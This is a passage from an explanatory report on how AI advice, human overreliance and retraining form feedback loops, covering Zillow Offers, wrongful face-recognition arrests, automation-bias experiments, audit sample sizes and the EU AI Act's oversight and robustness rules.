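The property website Zillow had a stronger incentive to notice its mistakes because they cost it money. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes, relying on the company's own forecasts of their sale prices. In October 2021 it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year. At first it blamed a backlog of renovations and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021).

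In early November 2021, Zillow closed its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The write-down comes to about $31,000 per home bought that quarter. Chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

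Zillow's purchases may have distorted its own forecasts. If it overpaid for a house, the sale might raise its estimates for similar houses nearby, and so its next offers. Malik and Manzoor found that link in Zillow's published estimates. But in its announcements, the company mentioned unpredictable prices and limited capacity, not feedback, and did not say whether it counted its own purchases as ordinary sales in the forecasts behind its offers.

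Zillow's losses could also have happened without a feedback loop. House prices were changing quickly during the pandemic, and a forecast can fail because the market turns. Sellers' choices could also have caused losses. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and Zillow offers $320,000 for one and $280,000 for the other. Only the first owner is likely to accept. Zillow would then overpay for most of the houses it bought, even if its estimates were right on average.

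Zillow could test these explanations with its own records. If feedback was important, the forecasts should have been furthest above resale prices in neighbourhoods where the company had bought the most homes, and recalculating them without those purchases should lower them. If the problem was which sellers accepted its offers, leaving out the purchases should change the forecasts much less. No such test is public, so the feedback explanation remains a conjecture.

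Reselling the homes exposed the errors in Zillow's forecasts, whatever their cause. Buyers did not have to pay the forecast price, and Zillow, unlike the Dutch and Australian authorities, could not make anyone else cover the difference. This feedback came late because most of the homes bought that quarter had not yet sold, but it was hard to ignore.

### A witness who seems to confirm a face match

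In the wrongful arrests that followed face recognition searches, a feedback loop could form within a single investigation. Police with a picture of an unknown suspect use software to search a database for similar faces. One system used in Florida holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. In a database that large, the software can find a stranger who closely resembles the suspect even if the suspect isn't in the database.

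Police policies commonly treat a facial recognition match as a lead that needs independent confirmation. A detective may seek that confirmation by putting the person's photograph in a lineup and asking a witness to choose. But the software picked that person for resembling the culprit, and the other people in the lineup may look less like the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit's face fairly well may therefore choose the innocent lookalike for the same reason the software did.

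Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit from a lineup 80 per cent of the time, and an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit 10 per cent of the time. If the detective puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent before the lineup, an identification raises it to 89 per cent (odds of 8 to 1). Now suppose the suspect, if innocent, is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60 per cent of the time. The identification then raises the chance of guilt only to 57 per cent (odds of 4 to 3). A detective who still feels 89 per cent sure has counted one resemblance as two pieces of evidence, an error called correlation neglect.

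Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists 14 publicly known wrongful arrests by American police after a false facial recognition match. Tainted lineups contributed to at least seven of them. One of the 14 was the arrest of Beau Burgess in Orlando, Florida, in August 2025. According to Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong*, officers used the software, relied on a decades-old mugshot and put Burgess in a lineup, where a hotel employee identified him. The state attorney later dropped the case.

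A match can also seem to gain support as it passes between investigators. Someone on an email list for investigators ran a picture of a bank fraud suspect through face recognition software and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a woman in Oklahoma. The bank's investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from such software, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. The result of a single search now looked like a recognition backed by another police investigation. Detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought they looked alike. Williams, who according to Yu and Wessler had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

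### What exposed the false matches

The decisive evidence in these cases was usually unrelated to faces. Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud in Kentucky, showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to go ahead, writing that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide whether he is liable.

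Police forces do not necessarily learn from correcting a single case. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system matched a man named Jason Killinger with someone the casino had banned, and an officer arrested him. A detective later watched video of the banned man and saw that he was a different person. Court records indicate that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The casino's security director testified that about 10 per cent of the system's alerts were false, while a former guard estimated up to half. Without a record of mistakes, neither the police nor the casino could determine which estimate was more accurate.

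The latest count, made by Clare Garvie of the Policing Project in September 2026, is at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Osorio is not on Yu and Wessler's earlier list, although he was arrested before several people who are on it. Such lists grow partly because old cases come to light, so they can't show whether wrongful arrests are becoming more common.

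In these reports, the software's result influenced a witness or detective, whose judgement then appeared to support it. None of the reports shows that a false match became training data for a later version of the software.

### From single cases to general claims

One well-documented case can show that a mechanism is possible outside a laboratory. The ministry's letters prove that a government trained a model on reviews of the model's own selections, and the lineup cases show how an error can carry over into a supposedly independent check that is meant to catch it.

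Estimating how often this happens would require knowing about the cases that went well and those that nobody noticed. Whether sixteen wrongful arrests is a large number depends on how many searches police ran, how many led to arrests and how many false matches ended in a guilty plea or a quietly abandoned case. Even an official error rate may measure something else. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* describes a trial of live face recognition in which police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The wrong alerts were 0.0009 per cent of the faces scanned but nearly 4 per cent of all alerts, and neither figure measures how often officers acted on a wrong alert.

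Case reports also cannot show what would have happened without the system. Dutch reviewers would still have applied harsh rules to the claims they examined, Australian officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, and witnesses picked innocent people from lineups long before police had face recognition. These systems may have changed how many people suffered, or which people, but a case report has no comparison group to measure the difference.

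The closest comparison comes from North Dakota. Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo obtained a warrant for her arrest over a series of bank thefts. According to her lawsuit, they relied only on a face recognition match. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. The match therefore did not make the arrest inevitable, but West Fargo's decision does not show what Fargo's detective would have done without a match. The detective might have left the thefts unsolved, found the thief, or arrested someone else who looked like the thief.

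## Tests of ways to prevent drift

Police in West Fargo reportedly took no action on a face match because no other evidence supported it. An organisation can try to make such caution routine by changing how people see advice, who decides which cases, what enters the training data, or how a model treats evidence that came from its own output. Most of the experiments test changes to how people see advice, usually in a single session with a model that does not learn from the participants.

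### Making people think before they accept advice

Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements. Medical researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before they saw the suggestion.

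When the AI was wrong, people in the three forcing designs followed it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People in the forcing designs found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. People without AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy.

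Over all the questions, people found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since forcing made them much more accurate when the AI was wrong, it must have made them less accurate when the AI was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 per cent on those questions. If this rough estimate is correct, forcing improves total accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. Losing some accuracy when the AI is right to catch more of its errors might still be worthwhile in a feedback loop, because retraining perpetuates the errors people accept.

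People also have to tolerate the designs. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when they used the designs that they liked less and trusted less. Cognitive forcing made participants better at finding the ingredient to replace, whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. Those who did enjoy it gained more on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

A lighter approach is to show people which advice to check more closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in which planted errors misled physicians trained to use AI. Seventy-two physicians, also trained to use AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy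 on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

Three language models produced the signal by rating their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the signal was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 per cent, and orange in between. With a usual accuracy of 90 per cent, for example, an average confidence of 80 per cent would give red and 97 per cent would give orange.

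Physicians with the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives only this average over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would average about 15 points in those cases, but physicians may also have followed more of the correct advice when the signal was green.

The trial also can't separate the effect of prompting physicians to think from that of giving them a second opinion, because a red signal showed them that other models had low confidence in the recommendation. The errors may have been easy for those models to detect because researchers had inserted them. In ordinary use, the model itself makes the errors, and other models may make the same ones.

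### When the right answer is already on the page

People sometimes leave an error in place even when they have all the information they need to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade one piece of student work. The work had five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Teachers saw either four right answers, worth 8 points, or one, worth 2. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

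| Suggested grade | Average distance from the right grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the right grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The label made a statistically clear difference only when the grade was too harsh. The distance was then 0.30 points (22 per cent) larger with the AI label after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, and 0.20 points (14 per cent) larger without adjustment. But lenient grades left larger errors regardless of the label, so the experiment does not show that AI grading would lower marks overall.

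Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. This explanation is uncertain because teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade, and the paper reports that they considered human graders more capable than AI in both situations. Younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers seemed to defer more to the harsh AI grade, but some of these differences could be due to chance.

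The experiment examined a weakness in human oversight but did not test a remedy. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports that the researchers are developing a training programme for teachers and plan to study simple, low-cost interventions.

### Explanations and probabilities

Developers often add an explanation to help people judge an AI's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with a display of the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer. Separate groups of 20 students used each form of support on visual pattern puzzles and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions.

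The table compares these results with those for cognitive forcing. It gives the percentage of questions people answered correctly, and the arrows show the change from the first kind of support to the second.

| Comparison | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals: immediate advice → forcing | 72 → 67 (estimated) | 8 → 27 | 56 → 57 |
| Puzzles: explanation → probabilities | 84.2 → 75.8 | 16.2 → 37.5 | 57.0 → 60.5 |
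| LSAT: answer only → probabilities | 62.5 → 55.0 | 27.5 → 35.0 | 48.5 → 47.0 |
| LSAT: answer only → explanation | 62.5 → 89.2 | 27.5 → 47.5 | 48.5 → 72.5 |

In the first three comparisons, people caught more of the AI's errors but made less use of its correct answers. The differences between forms of support on the puzzles could be due to chance, and the probabilities on the LSAT had no clear effect on accuracy. Only the explanations on the LSAT substantially improved the results in both columns, and people still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

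Explanations by human experts helped less on the LSAT, with 55.5 per cent of answers correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. But the two tasks used different AI systems, and the LSAT system often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were a poor warning of errors. Developers therefore can't assume that a display that worked for one task and model will work for another.

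### Deciding before seeing the advice

One of the forcing designs asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. It worked about as well as the button and the delay. In a feedback loop, it has the added benefit of recording what people thought before they saw the advice, while still giving everyone the advice.

Answering first may also make people less willing to change their minds. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students solved puzzles alone and then saw the AI's answer. They knew that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, but their accuracy rose only from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 65 per cent of the time. When the AI's answer conflicted with theirs, they adopted it 82 per cent of the time if they were least confident in their own answer and 36 per cent of the time if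 they were most confident. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much of this resistance came from answering first. An explanation shown afterwards made participants more confident but no more accurate.

In the chest X-ray experiment, 35 of the 227 radiologists assessed each patient first without AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues included this arrangement to check that their results did not depend on radiologists forgetting the patients between sessions. Across all the arrangements they tested, the AI's predictions did not improve average accuracy, so asking people for a first answer does not guarantee that they will combine it well with the AI's advice.

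### Giving each case to a person or the AI

If people combine advice badly with their own judgement, an organisation can assign each case entirely to a person or to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to assign X-ray cases. Their rule used the AI's prediction for each patient and condition to select a radiologist alone, the AI alone or a radiologist with AI, taking account of accuracy and the cost of the radiologist's time. Most cases went to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. Many more would have gone to radiologists with AI if the radiologists had correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement.

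Cohen and colleagues made a similar calculation for the visual puzzles. Their rule accepted the AI's top answer when the AI gave it a much higher probability than the next, and otherwise kept the answer of a participant who had seen the probabilities. Accuracy rose from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent. The rule used more of the AI's correct answers (95.0 per cent instead of 75.8) but caught fewer of its errors (31.2 per cent instead of 37.5).

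Both results come from reanalysing existing answers, so neither shows how people would behave if they knew the AI had taken the other cases. The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening is closer to a real test, because the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. In the pooled experiments on generative AI, gains also tended to be larger when the AI took over part of the work.

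Assigning cases by the AI's confidence can let its confident errors enter the training data unchecked. In the invented clinic, the 20 patients with atypical heart failure resemble asthma patients in the records, so the model would probably diagnose asthma with high confidence. No doctor would then examine them, and the model's own diagnosis would become training data. To find such errors, the clinic would have to send a random sample of the high-confidence cases to a doctor.

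### Keeping some decisions free of advice

The same idea can protect the training data. Suppose the clinic's software hides its advice for a randomly chosen tenth of patients, and the vendor trains each new model only on those patients' diagnoses. In the earlier example, the doctors found 80 of 100 heart failure cases without AI, each model missed 10 of the cases in its training records, and the doctors accepted half of its wrong suggestions. Every new model would now learn from the 80 cases that doctors find unaided and would find 70 of them, and doctors using it would record 75. If the vendor trained on all the records instead, the doctors would eventually record only 70.

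The held-out cases would stop the decline at 75, but they would not bring the doctors back to 80 or reveal the 20 cases that doctors miss on their own. There might also be too few of them, since only about 10 of the 100 patients held out each year would have heart failure. A model trained on such a small sample could lose more than 10 cases.

A doctor who has used the model for years may also apply its tendencies when its advice is hidden, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did in their first answers. In the Polish colonoscopy study, days without AI served as held-out cases. Researchers could find a fall in detection on those days only because they also had figures from before the AI was introduced. A hospital that wants to monitor for this change has to collect baseline figures before it starts using the system.

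A lender needs a different kind of exception. It can accept a few randomly chosen people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. If 45 of 50 newcomers in the earlier example repaid, the lender could estimate that the group's repayment rate is between about 79 and 96 per cent. That would rule out the model's figure of 70 per cent, but not a rate just below the lender's threshold of 80 per cent.

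None of this works unless the organisation records which decisions involved advice. A useful record of each case would include the person's first answer, the advice and the version of the model that gave it, whether the person opened the advice, the final decision, and any later outcome. The vendor could then exclude advised decisions from training or give them less weight. With a similar record, the Maryland police might have learned that the "recognition" of Kimberlee Williams began with a face recognition search. Such records can't show how much the advice influenced someone, and the origin of an AI's argument can still be lost when someone copies it into an email or a report.

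These measures come from the models of feedback loops, in which independent data limits or removes the error. Researchers have not yet compared organisations that use these measures with organisations that do not. The closest evidence from people is the experiment by Hardy and colleagues, in which resampling earlier judgements weakened the spread of bias.

### What independent data costs

Withholding useful advice can harm people. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI among about 53,000 women. If a screening programme withheld the AI from 10,000 women to get independent readings, it could expect to find about 14 fewer cancers at screening. The delayed diagnosis could be serious for some of the women affected.

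Withholding a model's output does more harm when people need treatment at once. In the invented hospital with a sepsis model, early treatment reduces the number of cases from 60 to 20 per 100 patients with certain warning signs. If the hospital hid the alert for 10 of these patients and they went untreated, about 6 would develop sepsis instead of 2. The hospital would gain only a very imprecise estimate of the risk without treatment.

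Randomly withholding a model's advice is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the advice helps, which is the usual ethical basis for a randomised trial. Once there is good evidence that the advice prevents serious harm, a hospital can instead ask doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the advice. These diagnoses are somewhat less independent of the model than ones made without any advice, because doctors who expect advice may make less effort, but no patient goes without the benefit of the model.

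Accepting risky cases can also lose money and harm people. Suppose a lender makes 50 loans at random to applicants it would normally refuse, earning $500 on each repaid loan and losing $2,000 on each default. If 70 per cent of the borrowers repay, the lender will lose $12,500. If 90 per cent repay, it will earn $12,500 and learn that it has been refusing good customers. The borrowers who default may also end up with debts and a damaged credit record. With bail, someone released at random might commit a violent crime against a person who had no part in the decision. A court could limit the experiment to less serious charges, but it would then learn nothing about the defendants it left out. Detaining low-risk people at random to balance the data would punish them for the sake of research.

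### How many cases an audit needs

An audit compares decisions with the ground truth, and its size depends on what it has to detect. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the accuracy of its advised decisions has fallen from 90 to 85 per cent. It checks a random sample of cases from before the suspected fall and another from after. A standard formula gives the number of cases in each sample:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

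Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracy before and after. The factor 7.85 gives the audit an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall and a 5 per cent risk of finding a change when there is none. For a fall from 90 to 85 per cent,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 683.

The hospital would therefore have to check almost 1,400 cases in total. Smaller falls require far larger audits.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cases to check in each period |
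|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | About 200 |
| 90% | 85% | About 680 |
| 90% | 88% | About 3,800 |
| 90% | 89% | About 14,700 |

Even a five-point fall in the share of cases that doctors recognise is hard to detect when the condition is rare. Doctors at the invented clinic recognised 80 per cent of heart failure cases before they started to use the model and 75 per cent afterwards. Detecting this fall would take about 1,090 heart failure patients in each period. The clinic sees only 100 a year, so it would need 11 years of data from before the change and 11 from after. Many clinics could pool their audits, provided they used the same model and definitions.

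A much smaller audit can show that hidden errors exist. In the clinic's first year with advice, 925 patients have asthma according to both the model and the records, but 25 of them actually have heart failure. If the clinic scanned the hearts of 100 of these 925 patients, chosen at random, it would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one missed case. To examine overreliance, it could scan the 10 patients for whom the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the advice. It would find that the doctors had abandoned a correct diagnosis for about half of them.

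A check has to be independent of the decisions it is checking. Agarwal and colleagues considered medical records a poor standard even for chest conditions that have a definitive test, because whether a patient gets the test depends on the radiologist's recommendation. The patients whom both the radiologist and the AI missed are therefore the least likely to be tested. The results of a check also depend on how the right answer is defined. Other definitions agreed with the five specialists' verdict in at least 88.9 per cent of cases, so a different definition could change up to about one verdict in nine. A hospital that changed its definition between two audits might mistake the effect for a fall in accuracy.

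### Training a model to discount repeated reports

Audits check for errors after a decision. Another approach is to stop a model from becoming more certain when it receives its own output as input. For example, a user may quote a chatbot's summary of a report, and a colleague may paste the quotation into a later conversation. The chatbot's input then contains several statements that rest on one observation. If the model treated them as separate evidence, it would be committing correlation neglect.

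Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to avoid drift. Each question had two possible answers. The model's input included every source's past accuracy and showed whether each report contained a new observation or repeated an earlier one.

Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and a source has been right 8 times and wrong twice. Huang and colleagues' method estimates the source's reliability at 75 per cent, so after one report from it, the model should assign the reported answer a probability of 75 per cent. That probability should stay the same if three people repeat the report, but rise to 90 per cent if a second source with the same record reaches the same answer from its own observation.

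Ordinary training gave the models examples with the correct probability. The new method also penalised them if their answer changed after a mere repetition, or if their response to new evidence depended on how many repetitions came before it. The table shows how far the models' answers moved after eight repetitions, in log odds.

| Model | Ordinary training | New method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
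| Qwen3-4B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 91% |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.11 | 0.12 | 89% |

An upward shift of 1.01 in log-odds would raise a model's confidence from 75 to 89 per cent, while a shift of 0.09 would raise it only to 77 per cent. The models' errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41 and 44 per cent, so they had not simply learned to ignore everything.

Huang and colleagues then simulated three rounds of a feedback loop. In each round, one new report came from the model and one to three came from simulated people who repeated existing evidence. A formula made these people repeat evidence more often when the model was confident and they trusted the model. The new method reduced the shift in the models' answers and two other measures of error by 65 to 91 per cent. But no real people took part, and real people may reword a claim, leave out part of it or add their own opinion.

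The models also received a complete and correct record of where every report came from, which is often missing outside an experiment. In the farm trial, only 15 per cent of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, so the explanations would usually give a later model no sign that the arguments began with an AI. Counting the first observation only once also does not correct it if it is wrong.

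### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions both automation bias and feedback loops. The relevant rules cover systems the law classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. The article sets no minimum for how many errors people have to catch. The Greek teachers could see which answers were right and were free to change the grade, but on average they corrected only part of the error.

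When software identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for the police. A second person helps less if both people rely on the same resemblance that misled the software.

Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The article does not prescribe a particular method, such as held-out cases or audits. It clearly covers a system that updates itself in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a vendor that releases a newly trained version once a year, as in the invented clinic. It does not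 address users who absorb a model's errors while the model stays the same.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.
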